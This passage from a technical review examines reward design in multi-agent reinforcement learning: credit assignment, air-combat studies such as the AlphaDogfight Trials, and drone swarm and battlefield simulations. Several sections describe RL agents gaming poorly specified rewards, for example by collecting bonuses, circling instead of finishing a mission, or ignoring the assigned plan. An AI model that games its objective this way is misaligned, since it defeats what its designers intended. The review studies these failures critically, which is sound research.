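Most of COMA's gain over separate critics came from its central critic. The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points, and the margins of error overlap in three of the four battles. In the mixed battle, the hand-written rule beat every learned method's average, although the best single COMA policy won 65%. Foerster and colleagues also found that exploration, not the size of the central critic, limited larger teams. Amato describes COMA as very influential but little used today, because newer methods tend to outperform it.

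### Value decomposition

Sunehag and colleagues kept the team reward and divided the estimate of the team's future return among the agents, so nobody has to write individual rewards. Each agent has a network that takes its own observations and produces a value for each possible action. The training program adds the values of the actions the agents took to estimate the team's return. It then adjusts all the networks together to bring this sum closer to the reward that followed plus the estimated return from the next step on. After training, each agent takes the action with its own highest value. Because the team estimate is a sum, these separate choices also maximize it.

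They tested the method on seven tasks for two players in small mazes, with ten runs per task. It did much better than a single network controlling both players or two players learning independently from the team reward. In a game where the team earned 3 for picking up an object and 5 for delivering it, each player's value rose just before its own deliveries, even though both players received the reward. The lazy agent problem still appeared in the version with one narrow corridor. Players that shared one network and received a label for their role learned that version perfectly.

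Some missions have scores that a sum cannot represent, including the two-drone example. If the training data contain all four combinations equally often, the closest sums are 4 for both drones at A (true score 3), 3 for a split (true score 4) and 2 for both at B (true score 1). Each drone then chooses A, and the team scores 3 instead of 4. The data change as the drones learn, so two drones with different networks may still split, but the method does not guarantee it.

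QMIX, the best-known successor, replaces the sum with a mixing network in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team estimate. This covers more missions than a sum does, but not this one, because a drone's better choice depends on where the other drone goes. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the condition this family of methods relies on: the actions that are best for each agent separately must together be the best joint action.

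### Newer ways to assign credit

Yang and Liu argue that difference rewards, COMA and value decomposition all leave noise that grows with the team, because they extract each agent's signal from the shared return. This is plausible for missions in which all agents affect one another, but too strong for the ten pairs of drones, where the subtraction removes the other pairs' contributions exactly. Their method uses an engineering model of a good overall state, such as an even load across servers, and pushes each agent's actions toward it. In simulated server scheduling and power generation, training converged within ten episodes on average with up to 1,500 agents. A drone team could use the method only if its designers had a comparable model of a good deployment.

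*COSAC* (2026) applies the counterfactual idea to teams whose members act in a fixed order. It credits each agent for its own contribution and its effect on later agents, without a critic or extra reward calculations. *s³* (2026), which studies swarms of language models, has eight teams attempt the same problem and gives every member its team's score relative to the average of the eight. Behavior common to good and bad teams cancels out, but an idle member of a winning team gets the same credit as the members who did the work.

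### Learning a separate shaping reward for each agent

Each agent could also learn an extra reward, with no central critic. Akella (2025) tested this in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* with three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent had a small network that learned a shaping reward from the agent's own observations. This reward was not in potential form, so the shaping theorem does not cover it. Akella compared the method with IPPO, in which agents learn independently, and with MAPPO, a related method with a central critic. Each method trained for 5,000 episodes of 25 steps, with three random seeds.

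| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (central critic) | 1.92 | 0.273 |
| IPPO (independent) | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| Learned shaping for each agent | −24.20 | 0.888 |

The learned rewards gave no measurable improvement over plain independent learning. Akella concludes that tasks requiring close coordination need central training. However, MAPPO had the highest reward and covered the fewest landmarks. Akella attributes this to its agents positioning themselves to reduce the total distance to the landmarks. The bonuses Akella added to the reward may also explain it. The original reward consists only of penalties, so a positive score of 1.92 must include bonuses, and one of them rewarded agents for being near a landmark without covering it.

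The paper's text and settings table are also inconsistent about whether the agents with learned shaping received these bonuses too. The reported effect size of 2.84 between MAPPO and learned shaping does not match the reported averages and spreads, which imply a value of about 42. The study covers one task, three agents and one design of shaping network, as Akella acknowledges, and this is too little to establish the fundamental limit in the title.

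### Individual rewards for mission-oriented drones

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) compares individual and shared rewards for simulated drones on a grid. Each task, such as inspecting a wind turbine, takes one to five steps of work, and the drones must return to base before their batteries run out. There are as many drones as tasks. At each step the program moves the drones one after another and rewards each for the work its own action completed. At the end, a successful drone gets a bonus for its remaining charge, and a drone that ran out of power gets a penalty. In the shared version, all drones get the same reward.

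On a 5-by-5 grid with two to ten drones, shared and individual rewards led to similar success rates, but drones with individual rewards needed fewer steps, and the difference was largest with six and eight drones. Li and Li then enlarged the grid in stages to 8 by 8 and the team from 10 to 26 drones. Success stayed near 100% with individual rewards but fell sharply with the shared reward, where missions ran close to the 600-step limit. Li and Li attribute the gap to credit assignment, which fits the argument about noise.

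Their individual reward, however, does not send both drones to A, because once a drone has done a step of work, no other drone can earn anything for it. In the two-site example, a drone that reported on A after its teammate would earn 0, but it would earn 1 at B. The reward is therefore close to a difference reward, and to the marginal returns in greedy task allocation. The battery bonus does favor idling, since a drone that leaves the work to others keeps more charge. But a step of work earns 1 and uses less than 0.5% of the battery, so the bonus would need a very large weight to make idling worthwhile.

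The shared reward came from an earlier paper by the same group, so the two versions may differ in more than who receives the reward. The grid also grew with the team, so we can't tell how much of the shared reward's failure came from having more drones and how much from the longer distances.

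## Reward choices in air-combat studies

In air combat, unlike in the two-site example, an opponent can destroy the aircraft. The designer has to set a penalty for losses as well as a reward for successes, and their ratio determines which risks are worth taking. Suppose a policy receives 1 for destroying an opponent and loses 1 when its own aircraft goes down, and every fight ends one way or the other. If staying away scores 0, attacking is better whenever the chance of winning is above one half. If the penalty for a lost aircraft is 2, the chance has to be above two thirds. In general, if the reward for a win is K and the penalty for a loss is L, the break-even chance is L / (K + L).

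A reward is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. The first of these rewards is zero-sum when both sides use it, and an exchange in which both aircraft go down gives each side 0. Under the second reward, each side receives −1 for the same exchange. Researchers have trained simulated fighters with both kinds, and one well-known simulator supplied a reward that ignored losses.

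### Lockheed Martin's three policies

DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams built software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in one-on-one dogfights (close-range air fights). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021, revised 2022) describes Lockheed Martin's entry.

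In the simulator, an aircraft damages its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, at 500 to 3,000 feet, and does more damage at shorter range. A fight ends when one aircraft has no health left or after 300 seconds, and an aircraft that drops below 1,000 feet loses. The simulator's own reward counted only the damage an agent dealt, so an untrained agent would rarely earn any. Taking damage reduced an agent's reward only if the agent was defeated and could deal no more. The Lockheed Martin team wrote its own shaped rewards, which also penalized an agent for coming under fire.

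The team trained three policies to fly the aircraft and a fourth, the selector, to choose ten times per simulated second which of the three was in control. The three flying policies had the same observations and the same kind of network, but different rewards and different starting positions in their practice fights.

The first policy aimed for what pilots call the control zone, a region behind an opponent where nothing the opponent does can remove the attacker's advantage. The position term in its reward is close to 1 per step when the agent is behind its opponent and pointing at it. The term is close to −1 when the agent is directly in front of its opponent, even if the agent is pointing straight at it. A head-on attack therefore scores as badly on this term as fleeing with the opponent close behind.

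For the other two policies, called shooters, the team replaced this term with one that depends only on where the agent's nose points: 0 when it points at the opponent and −1 when it points directly away. The angle off the opponent's tail no longer counted, so a head-on attack scored as well as one from behind. The shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, although no term specifically rewarded head-on attacks.

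Each shooter also receives a reward while it holds the opponent in its gun cone and a penalty while the opponent holds it in theirs. For the conservative shooter, both amounts are 3 at almost any distance within range. When two aircraft fly straight at each other, both have a shot and the two terms cancel, so a head-on exchange of fire has no net effect on this reward. The published formula for the penalty has an extra minus sign that would reward an agent for coming under fire, but Pope and colleagues describe the term as a penalty.

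The aggressive shooter policy earns twice as much reward for a shot from 1,000 feet as for one from 2,900 feet. It takes the shots that do the most damage, even when they leave it open to a counter-maneuver. The conservative shooter tries to keep a firing position, even one that scores little. The defensive terms lead the aggressive shooter to make less effort to avoid distant shots than close ones, while the conservative shooter avoids both equally.

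Which policy did better depended on the starting position and the opponent. The aggressive shooter did better from head-to-head starting positions, and the control-zone policy did better from neutral ones, where position mattered more. The conservative shooter won slightly more often against the most aggressive versions of the complete agent, and the aggressive shooter won slightly more often against the most defensive versions.

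### How the team judged and revised its rewards

A former pilot and an Air Force officer judged the policies' behavior by watching a few playbacks, and the team revised the reward functions until it was satisfied. Experts can quickly recognize a style of flying from playbacks, but they can easily miss rare behavior. If a policy did something dangerous in one fight out of 20, someone who watched five fights would have a 77% chance of missing it. The team also measured win rates against a fixed set of opponents, but win rates don't measure how a policy flies.

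The selector had its own reward, and the team tried several versions of it, all of which included the gun terms. The table shows each version's combined results from 300 test fights, 100 against each of three opponents.

| Version of the agent | Other terms in the selector's reward | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Altitude, position behind the opponent | 169 | 74 | 57 |
| 7 | Altitude, nose pointing at the opponent | 181 | 70 | 49 |
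| 9b (entered in the final) | Altitude, nose pointing at the opponent | 191 | 57 | 52 |
| 10 | None | 150 | 59 | 91 |
| 11b | Altitude, nose pointing at the opponent | 184 | 58 | 58 |

Version 10, whose reward had only the gun terms, lost about as often as versions 9b and 11b but won far fewer fights because many more ended in draws. The small penalty for pointing away from the opponent apparently helped the selector finish fights. But the versions also differed in things such as starting positions, training time and the number of policies to choose from (three for version 7, two for version 6), so the table can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

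DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest and built practice opponents for it. They warn that reward shaping can cause unintended behavior. It also limits an agent's ability to find the best policy, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. Their strongest agents learned by playing against earlier copies of themselves on tasks that gradually became harder. They argue that a well-designed sequence of tasks can make shaping unnecessary.

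### Heron's win and the flights that followed

In the final event in August 2020, Lockheed Martin's agent beat PhysicsAI's 13 to 2 in the semifinal and lost the final 16 to 4 to an agent from Heron Systems. Heron had 30 employees, according to TWZ's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight With Human Fighter* (2020). Heron's agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, 5 to 0. Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* adds that the pilot scored no hits. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5 to 0, taking aggressive shots head-on and from the side.

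Observers described Heron's agent similarly. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) credits its win over the pilot, Banger, to "aggressive and precise maneuvers". DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to aggressive, highly accurate forward gun attacks, and report that it won quickly at the merge, the moment when two aircraft first meet. Banger survived the early merges only in the last fight, by maneuvering hard to prolong it. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that the agent spent three days "playing chicken" with computer-flown fighters.

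Heron's aggressiveness could have come from its reward, which DeMay and colleagues do not describe, or from the rules of the contest. Pope and colleagues list damage, low altitude and time as the conditions that end a fight, and mention no penalty for a collision. Both aircraft also had perfect information about each other, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. A pilot in a real aircraft has reasons to avoid a head-on pass that the simulated agent did not have. The DARPA program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, acknowledged that the agent had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment".

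The trials were preparation for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger DARPA program in which software would handle tactical tasks such as dogfighting while a pilot supervised several aircraft. In 2020, TWZ reported that the program planned to start with small uncrewed aircraft and move to larger ones in two further phases. By August 2022, engineers at Edwards Air Force Base in California were updating the software of the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI can fly.

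The program later held the first dogfight between AI and a human pilot in real aircraft, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said dogfighting was a problem chosen for testing AI in the air and that its lessons apply to any task an autonomous system might have. The unused switch is good evidence about safety in those flights, but it does not show how a policy weighs attacking an opponent against protecting its own aircraft.

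### The price of a lost aircraft

Selmonaj and colleagues, from a Swiss AI institute and the research arm of the Swiss defense procurement agency, published their reward values and tested alternatives. Their simulator is simpler than the one in the trials. Aircraft fly at constant altitude with perfect information, and each team mixes two types, one that is more agile and carries rockets and one whose cannon has a longer range. Each type has a fight policy and an escape policy, and a commander policy chooses between them for each aircraft.

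The fight policy earns 1 to 2 for destroying an opponent. It loses 2 if an opponent destroys it, 2 if it destroys a teammate and 5 if it leaves the area. The researchers intended these values to leave an aircraft with no net gain if it destroys one opponent and then goes down, and with a loss if it destroys two opponents and then flies out of the area. In the second case, the aircraft earns at most 4 and loses 5, for a total of −1 or lower.

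The discount factor weakens the first of these intentions. Training used a factor of 0.95, so the penalty of 2 for a loss 14 steps after a kill is discounted to 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98, which is less than the smallest kill reward of 1. At the simulator's typical step of 0.1 seconds, an aircraft that goes down 1.4 seconds after its kill still earns a small positive net reward.

The reward for a kill has two parts. One is larger when the opponent is pointing away from the agent, which favors attacks from behind. The other is the share of ammunition the agent has used. Selmonaj and colleagues say this second part encourages efficiency, but the printed formula gives a larger reward for a kill after heavy firing than for the same kill with few shots. If the angle runs from 0 to 1, like the other scaled values in the paper, the reward for a head-on kill with few shots would also be close to 0,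 below the stated minimum of 1.

### Friendly fire and shared rewards

Under the standard reward, an agent receives the same penalty for destroying a teammate as for losing its own aircraft. An agent that destroys two opponents and one teammate still ends with a total reward between 0 and 2. To make all agents more careful, the researchers tested a version that also deducted 2 from the reward of the teammate who was hit. They compared it with the standard reward over 1,000 simulated two-against-two fights.

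The extra penalty reduced friendly fire, but it also slightly reduced every other event that Selmonaj and colleagues counted, including destroyed opponents, and noticeably more fights ended in draws. They concluded that accepting the risk of friendly fire can still improve combat performance, and kept the standard reward.

That conclusion depends on the performance measure, which counted a fight as a win if all opponents were destroyed, however many of the team's own aircraft survived. Losing a teammate to friendly fire affects this measure only by making the rest of the fight harder. If each lost teammate had lowered the score, the more cautious policy might have scored higher, but this is hard to check because the paper gives the comparison only in charts.

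Another version gave each agent its own reward plus half of its teammate's. The training curves did not clearly separate the versions, but the shared reward performed worst in the test fights. During training, the agile type earned more than before and the other type earned less, and the researchers suspected lazy agents. If the curves include the shared half, the two aircraft's own rewards differed by twice as much as the curves show, because half-sharing between two aircraft halves the difference between their rewards.

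Selmonaj and colleagues also report that the fight policy's remaining losses came mostly when the two aircraft faced each other and fired at the same moment, with equal chances. By the break-even formula, an even chance is worth taking only if the kill earns the full 2, and a kill that earns 1 would need a chance of two thirds.

### Bonuses for keeping away

The escape policy can fire but gets no reward for hitting. In the standard version, it receives only penalties for going down, destroying a teammate or leaving the area. The researchers compared this with two versions that rewarded distance from opponents at every step. In the first, an agent gained 0.1 for each step more than 13 km from its opponents and lost 0.1 for each step within 6 km. The second gave the bonus only if the agent was also flying faster than 600 knots.

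Agents with the penalties alone survived longest. Those with the speed bonus lost more often and, in recordings, flew out of the area more frequently. Selmonaj and colleagues explain that an agent can collect enough bonuses to keep its total reward positive even after it goes down. Twenty bonus steps add up to 2, which equals the penalty for a lost aircraft, and an episode has up to 300 steps.

A positive total doesn't by itself make going down attractive, however, since the agent still loses 2 and any later bonuses. The penalty for being close may have done more harm. Suppose an agent can't escape an opponent within 6 km, which destroys it after k steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalties for being close add up to 2 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ), and the penalty for losing the aircraft is 2 × 0.95ᵏ. Together they equal 2 for any k, so the agent gains nothing by surviving longer. With the standard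 reward, the agent loses only 2 × 0.95ᵏ, so each step of delay reduces its loss.

The researchers then trained the escape policy against their strongest fight policy. In fights of up to three against three, all its aircraft survived in more than half the encounters, though it succeeded less often as the number of aircraft grew.

### The commander's reward

The commander decides for each aircraft whether it should escape or attack one of the nearest opponents. While it trains, the fight and escape policies stay fixed. It earns 1 when one of its aircraft destroys an opponent, loses 1 when one goes down and loses 2 when one leaves the area. Losing one aircraft for each opponent destroyed therefore gives the commander a net reward of 0, while the fight policy can have a net loss of up to 1. The commander's reward also omits the penalty for destroying a teammate, so nothing separately discourages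 orders that put its aircraft in one another's line of fire.

The commander's reward also has an assessment term, which adds 0.1 for ordering an attack when an aircraft is close to its target and pointing at it, and 0.1 for ordering an escape when the positions are reversed. It subtracts 0.1 for choosing a target that is no longer in the fight. The table shows how the term changed results in three-against-three fights, with 1,000 test fights per row. A per-aircraft commander decides for each aircraft separately, and a whole-team commander decides for all of them at once.

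| Commander | Opponents it sees | Assessment term | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Draws (%) | Attack orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per aircraft | 2 | Yes | 63.7 | 16.2 | 20.1 | 87.1 |
| Per aircraft | 2 | No | 55.9 | 20.2 | 23.9 | 82.2 |
| Per aircraft | 3 | Yes | 48.2 | 26.3 | 25.5 | 84.9 |
| Per aircraft | 3 | No | 47.4 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 91.2 |
| Whole team | 2 | Yes | 59.1 | 16.5 | 24.4 | 88.9 |
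| Whole team | 2 | No | 60.6 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 82.1 |
| Whole team | 3 | Yes | 59.9 | 16.9 | 23.2 | 93.7 |
| Whole team | 3 | No | 55.5 | 18.8 | 25.7 | 84.8 |

The best commander won 63.7% of its fights, and the assessment term accounted for almost 8 percentage points of that. With three visible opponents, the term made the whole-team commander order more attacks but the per-aircraft commander order fewer.

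Selmonaj and colleagues say the term helped the per-aircraft commander but hurt the whole-team one, though their results don't fully support the second claim. They tested four whole-team versions, including two that could not choose their targets. The term lowered the win rate by 1.5 and 0.9 points in two versions, drops small enough to be due to chance over 1,000 fights, and raised it by 4.4 and 6.1 points in the other two.

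The best commander won more than half of its fights in even matches from two against two to five against five. When its side was outnumbered, wins, losses and draws were roughly balanced, and most fights with 10 or 15 aircraft per side ended in draws. Opponents usually had no commander and switched at random between fighting and escaping, with fighting three times as likely. When opponents always fought, the commander's win rate dropped to near 50% and it lost more often.

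A single policy trained with one reward that combined fighting with a bonus for distance performed worse than the system with separate policies. It also trained without the gradually harder opponents, so the combined reward may not have been the only reason it did worse.

Behavior also did not always match the purpose of a reward. In some lopsided fights, aircraft under the fight policy fled the area. Selmonaj and colleagues regard this as a possible failure because the commander should decide when to flee. They suggest that the policy had too little practice in such fights.

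### Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3

Fights beyond visual range, in which aircraft launch missiles at opponents the pilots can't see, raise the same questions over longer distances. In 2020, Piao and colleagues trained tactics for such fights with a sparse reward based only on kills. Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, consider the final result alone too sparse for efficient training. Their own reward, for two simulated aircraft against two, is a weighted sum of three terms:

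reward = 0.3 × result + 0.4 × advantage + 0.3 × threat

The agents receive a result reward of 1,000 for a victory or −1,000 for a defeat, only at the end. The advantage term is between 0 and 1 at each step, and is highest when an aircraft is close to its nearest opponent and pointing at it. The threat term is between −1 and 0, and falls as an incoming missile gets closer.

The terms have very different scales, although their three weights look nearly equal. After weighting, a victory is worth 300 and a step of perfect advantage is worth 0.4, so an aircraft would need 750 such steps to match one victory. As in the two-site example, discounting can reverse this order. With a discount factor of 0.99, a victory 200 steps away is worth about 40, as much as an endless run of perfect advantage. A commander could therefore learn little from the three weights alone about which aim comes first at a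 given moment.

The advantage reward can also outweigh the missile penalty. An aircraft that points straight at a very close opponent still earns close to 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per step when it is about to be hit by a missile. If the missile hits, no term directly penalizes the loss of the aircraft. The team loses the aircraft's later advantage rewards and may lose the fight, but a victory earns 300 whether one or two aircraft survive. Only the result term is zero-sum between the teams, since both sides can hold an advantage or face a missile at the same time.

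The agents won about 90% of their training fights after roughly 1,000 episodes, against opponents that became harder as the agents improved. They also beat agents trained with other learning methods in series of 1,000 simulated fights. In one recorded fight against a rule-based opponent, they evaded missiles, then turned toward the enemy and launched their own at close range. This suggests that the agents balanced survival and attack, but it is a single example.

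Li and colleagues say they chose the weights empirically and kept them fixed in every experiment. Their ablation tests removed parts of the training procedure but did not change the reward. The results therefore show that the agents learned to win under this reward, but not how much of their caution or aggression came from the weights.

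## Reward choices in swarm and battlefield tasking studies

Dogfight rewards depend mainly on hitting and being hit. A group mission also has shared aims, such as holding a formation, covering several places or keeping a radio network running, and each of these needs a reward value too. In the projects below, researchers chose these values, in one case together with army officers, and seldom explained them.

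### Five weights for a pursued swarm

*RALLY* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) trains eight simulated drones to cover target areas while a pursuer hunts them. A target counts as covered only while a formation of at least three drones is there, but the pursuer chases the nearest group of at least three, so gathering to cover a target also attracts the pursuer. Each target starts with an urgency of 1, and if the published rate of 0.003 applies to every step, a formation needs about 333 steps, a third of an episode, to bring the urgency to zero.

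Existing controllers handle the flying, so the system only has to decide where each drone should go. Every 50 steps, a language model on each drone proposes a target, and a small trained network gives the drone a role. A commander pursues its own best target, a coordinator weighs its own interest against the team's, and an executor mostly follows the coordinator. The drones then exchange proposals with their neighbors, and the language models settle on final targets. The role network learns from a team reward:

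reward = 15 × formation + 4 × navigation + 10 × completion − 100 × interference − 100 × collision

The weights Wang and colleagues publish aren't enough to tell which term matters most, as with the weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in air combat. They take the definitions of the terms from an earlier paper by the same group, and mention that the total is generally negative because the two penalties are so large.

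The language models also receive the mission in words. Their instructions describe the mission as both evading the pursuer and covering targets, define a threat as a pursuer within 3 meters, and recommend spreading out as the threat grows. The priorities are therefore set in both the reward weights and the text. If a designer halved the interference weight and retrained the role network, the instructions would still recommend spreading out at the same distance. The only link between the two is that Wang and colleagues discarded examples with a reward below −3,000 when they prepared training data for a smaller language model.

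Over 30 test episodes, RALLY had a higher average reward and a smaller spread than Wang and colleagues' earlier reinforcement learning system, which has no roles, and two systems based on language models. RALLY's lead over the earlier system grew when they added drones. With 9 to 11 drones, the earlier system kept forming the groups it had learned with eight and left targets uncovered, while RALLY's drones split up and covered them.

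The comparison is hard to interpret because it scores methods by the training reward. A version of RALLY in which every drone was an executor averaged about −3,000, which equals the penalty for 30 units of interference or collision alone. A method can improve on that by covering more targets or by getting caught less often, and the total doesn't show which. The methods might also rank differently with other reward weights. Wang and colleagues varied the number of drones, the target layout, the roles and the language model, but not the weights.

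They also tried adding a decoy role to draw the pursuer away, but the average reward fell, which they attribute to the extra coordination. A simpler explanation is that the pursuer goes after groups of three or more, so a lone decoy would do little to attract it. It is also unclear how dangerous the pursuer is, because the text describes it as twice as fast as the drones while the settings table gives it a lower top speed.

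### Weights that shift during training

In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Attacks*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let the reward weights change while the drones learn. Five simulated drones relay signals between five pairs of ground combat vehicles in an area 120 meters square, with two fixed jammers. At each step, a drone chooses one of seven moves and one of three transmission powers. The team reward is the total data rate plus a bonus for balanced workloads and good spacing, minus penalties for collision risk and flight energy.

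A controller adjusts the four weights during training, shifting the emphasis from safety to performance so that the drones first learn to avoid collisions and then to carry more traffic. According to the settings table, the adjustment begins after 80% of the 1.2 million training steps, leaving 240,000 for the shift. Nguyen and colleagues don't publish the initial weights, the final weights, or the controller's rule, so readers can't work out how much data rate the final reward would give up for a given reduction in collision risk.

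Each drone also has an individual reward, made up of its own data rate and a bonus for the number of vehicles assigned to it, minus the team's collision penalty. The assignment bonus encourages every drone to take part, which guards against lazy agents. In training, each drone learns from the sum

individual reward + λ × (how much better the team did than the critic expected)

plus the estimated value of what comes next. The number λ acts as another weight, and its value is also missing from the paper. It matters because flight energy appears only in the team reward. If λ were 0, a drone would have no reason to save energy.

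Nguyen and colleagues report a total data rate about 50% higher than that of the hand-written rules they used for comparison. Elsewhere they give the gain as "above 150% and nearly 200%", which agrees with the first figure if these are percentages of what the rules achieved, but the paper is unclear on this. Collisions were close to zero, but the reward alone can't explain this because all the drones, including those following the rules, had a safety mask that blocked moves about to cause a collision. The results come from one training run, with no other learning method for comparison.

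The reward has no term for jamming, which affects the drones only by lowering the data rate. Early in training the drones moved away from the jammers, and later they came closer again to serve the vehicles better. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as giving up some safety for performance. But the jammers can't damage a drone, so a drone that gains more signal than it loses by moving closer receives no separate penalty for the risk. The shifting weights may also have contributed to the change, and a run with fixed weights would have helped show whether they did.

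Changing the reward weights during training also makes the team reward curve harder to read, because the same flight scores differently before and after a change. Nguyen and colleagues plot data rate and collision penalty separately as well, and those curves are more useful.

### A completion bonus of 1,000

*AC-MASAC* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists every reward value for a simpler mission, in which a leader drone flies to a target and up to five followers stay close to it. The simulated area is 700 by 600 meters and has moving obstacles. The leader and followers have different rewards.

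| Drone | Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Within 40 m of the target (ends the episode) | 1,000 |
| Leader | Farther from the target | −0.001 × distance |
| Leader | Less than 20 m from an obstacle | −500 |
| Leader | 20 to 40 m from an obstacle | −2 |
| Leader | Less than 50 m from the boundary | −1 |
| Leader | Farthest follower more than 50 m away | −0.001 × distance |
| Leader | For each follower flying at nearly its speed | 1 |
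| Follower | Less than 40 m from the leader | 100 |
| Follower | 40 to 50 m from the leader | 10 |
| Follower | Farther from the leader | −0.01 × distance |
| Follower | Less than 50 m away and at nearly the leader's speed | 100 |

The arrival bonus is much larger than the leader's other rewards, but the leader can also earn rewards at every step. With five followers at matching speed, it earns 5 per step for as long as it keeps flying. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Liu and colleagues used, flying forever is worth 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500, which is less than the bonus. With about ten followers, the two would be worth the same, and with more, the leader's best policy would be to circle near the target without ever reaching it. The bonus is therefore large enough for the teams in the study but might fail for a larger swarm.

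The followers get no share of the bonus. A follower in position earns up to 200 per step, which adds up to almost 20,000 over a long flight, and the leader's arrival ends that reward. A follower can't do much to delay the leader, so the conflict may never show in its behavior. The per-step reward also discourages collisions, although the followers' reward has no term for obstacles. A collision by any drone ends the episode, so a follower that hits something loses everything it would have earned afterward, which can be far more than the leader's penalty of 500.

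Liu and colleagues trained the drones in five stages, from one follower and no obstacles to five followers and three obstacles. The researchers moved to the next stage when, over 15 episodes, the leader reached the target at least 90% of the time, the followers kept formation in at least 80% of steps, and the reward was steady enough. The researchers' goals are clearer from these thresholds than from the rewards, and a commander could understand the thresholds without knowing about discounting.

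In tests of 100 episodes per environment, their method had a higher success rate and kept formation better than two other learning methods and a conventional path planner that could not coordinate the followers. A third measure, meant to show efficiency, multiplies average episode length by success rate. It rises when missions take longer, so it can't show that one method is more efficient than another.

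Liu and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Without the component that lets a drone attend selectively to its teammates, formation keeping was more than 15% worse on average. The full method's final reward was about 82% higher than when it was trained without the stages. If that reward includes the followers' rewards, it mostly measures formation keeping, because a leader seldom receives more than a few points per step. None of these tests changed a reward value. The researchers explain what most terms are for, but not why arrival is worth 1,000 or an obstacle 500.

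### Doctrine as reward in ReLeGSim

Airbus staff and German army officers use ReLeGSim, a simulation of ground combat between battalions, to train software commanders. The German Armed Forces commissioned it for a study of military decision-making that began in 2020, and Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues reused it in 2022 for an agent that issues orders in simple language. The attacker must capture an area that the defender must hold, and one agent commands up to ten companies. The units are mostly tanks, but the simulation also handles drones, and the team intends to use its methods to plan drone swarm missions.

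Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Military Decision Support*, describe how they expanded the reward. In the short first version, the agent received a small reward for each step toward the target and a small penalty for each step away, which prevents the circling that the bicycle agent learned. It also received a large reward for capturing the area in time, adjusted for the number of its own units that survived. That adjustment is the only part of this version that weighs the mission against losses, and the paper doesn't give its size.

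The team then wanted the agent to carry out a specific operational plan so that the simulation could expose the plan's weaknesses. It added a reward for staying near the assigned route and a penalty for straying far from it. It then added rewards for other tactical instructions, and the reward function grew to more than 200 lines of code. The function became hard to maintain and understand, and its aims conflicted. For example, the aim of limiting losses could discourage the agent from pressing the attack that would capture the area.

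Möbius and colleagues report that agents trained with these rewards often put earning reward ahead of following the plan, and that their policies were often poor. A plausible explanation is that an agent penalized for leaving the route will still leave it whenever a detour earns more than the penalty subtracts. Raising the penalty makes detours rarer, but it also gives staying on the route more weight relative to everything else in the reward.

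Möbius and colleagues replaced the plan rewards with hard masking, which prevents an agent from choosing any action that would break the plan. An agent with an assigned route, for example, can only move along it. The reward could then return to the main objective, and the agents behaved more predictably. The team reports that masking outperformed reward shaping in their experiments but gives no figures for the comparison.

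Masking has a drawback, which they acknowledge. An agent that can never leave its route can't avoid a threat or use an opening beside it, and it never learns that a short detour would have helped. Masking is reasonable for testing a plan, because the result then depends on the plan and not on how freely the agent interpreted it. It could be a serious handicap for drones that have to cope with surprises.

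The team had also tried a strict chain of command, with separate agents for higher and lower units, but the lower units struggled to balance their orders with their own situation. Training an agent first without any plan worked better. Maps of where it moved and fought then showed routes that human planners could build into plans.

### Several objectives and a fading teacher

An earlier version of the project, described in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023), trained one policy to follow several priorities that an operator states in plain language. Each priority had its own reward. Early in training, the priority stayed the same and the agent received auxiliary rewards. Later, the program drew priorities at random, and when several applied at once, it added their rewards using weights that the paper doesn't list.

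Möbius and colleagues show the same policy under two instructions. When told to attack as quickly as possible, the agent advanced fast while still trying to win. It moved differently when told to lose as few units as possible, and the researchers say this is usually the better strategy. Training with three priorities was slower at first than training with one, but later reached higher win rates. The researchers think the varied goals made the agent explore more. The evidence is one chart from one stage of training, so it is suggestive at best.

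According to the same paper, an oversimplified reward can make units behave unrealistically. If only destroying enemies earns reward, units may put that ahead of other things officers care about, such as avoiding casualties or completing their mission. The team later had the opposite problem, when its 200 lines of reward code contained trade-offs that nobody could predict.

Möbius, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications*, tried to teach doctrine by example instead. Simple scripted agents follow basic military tactics, such as attacking from the flank, and the training program adds a term that encourages the learning agent to choose the same actions:

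training objective = usual objective + β × agreement with the scripted agent

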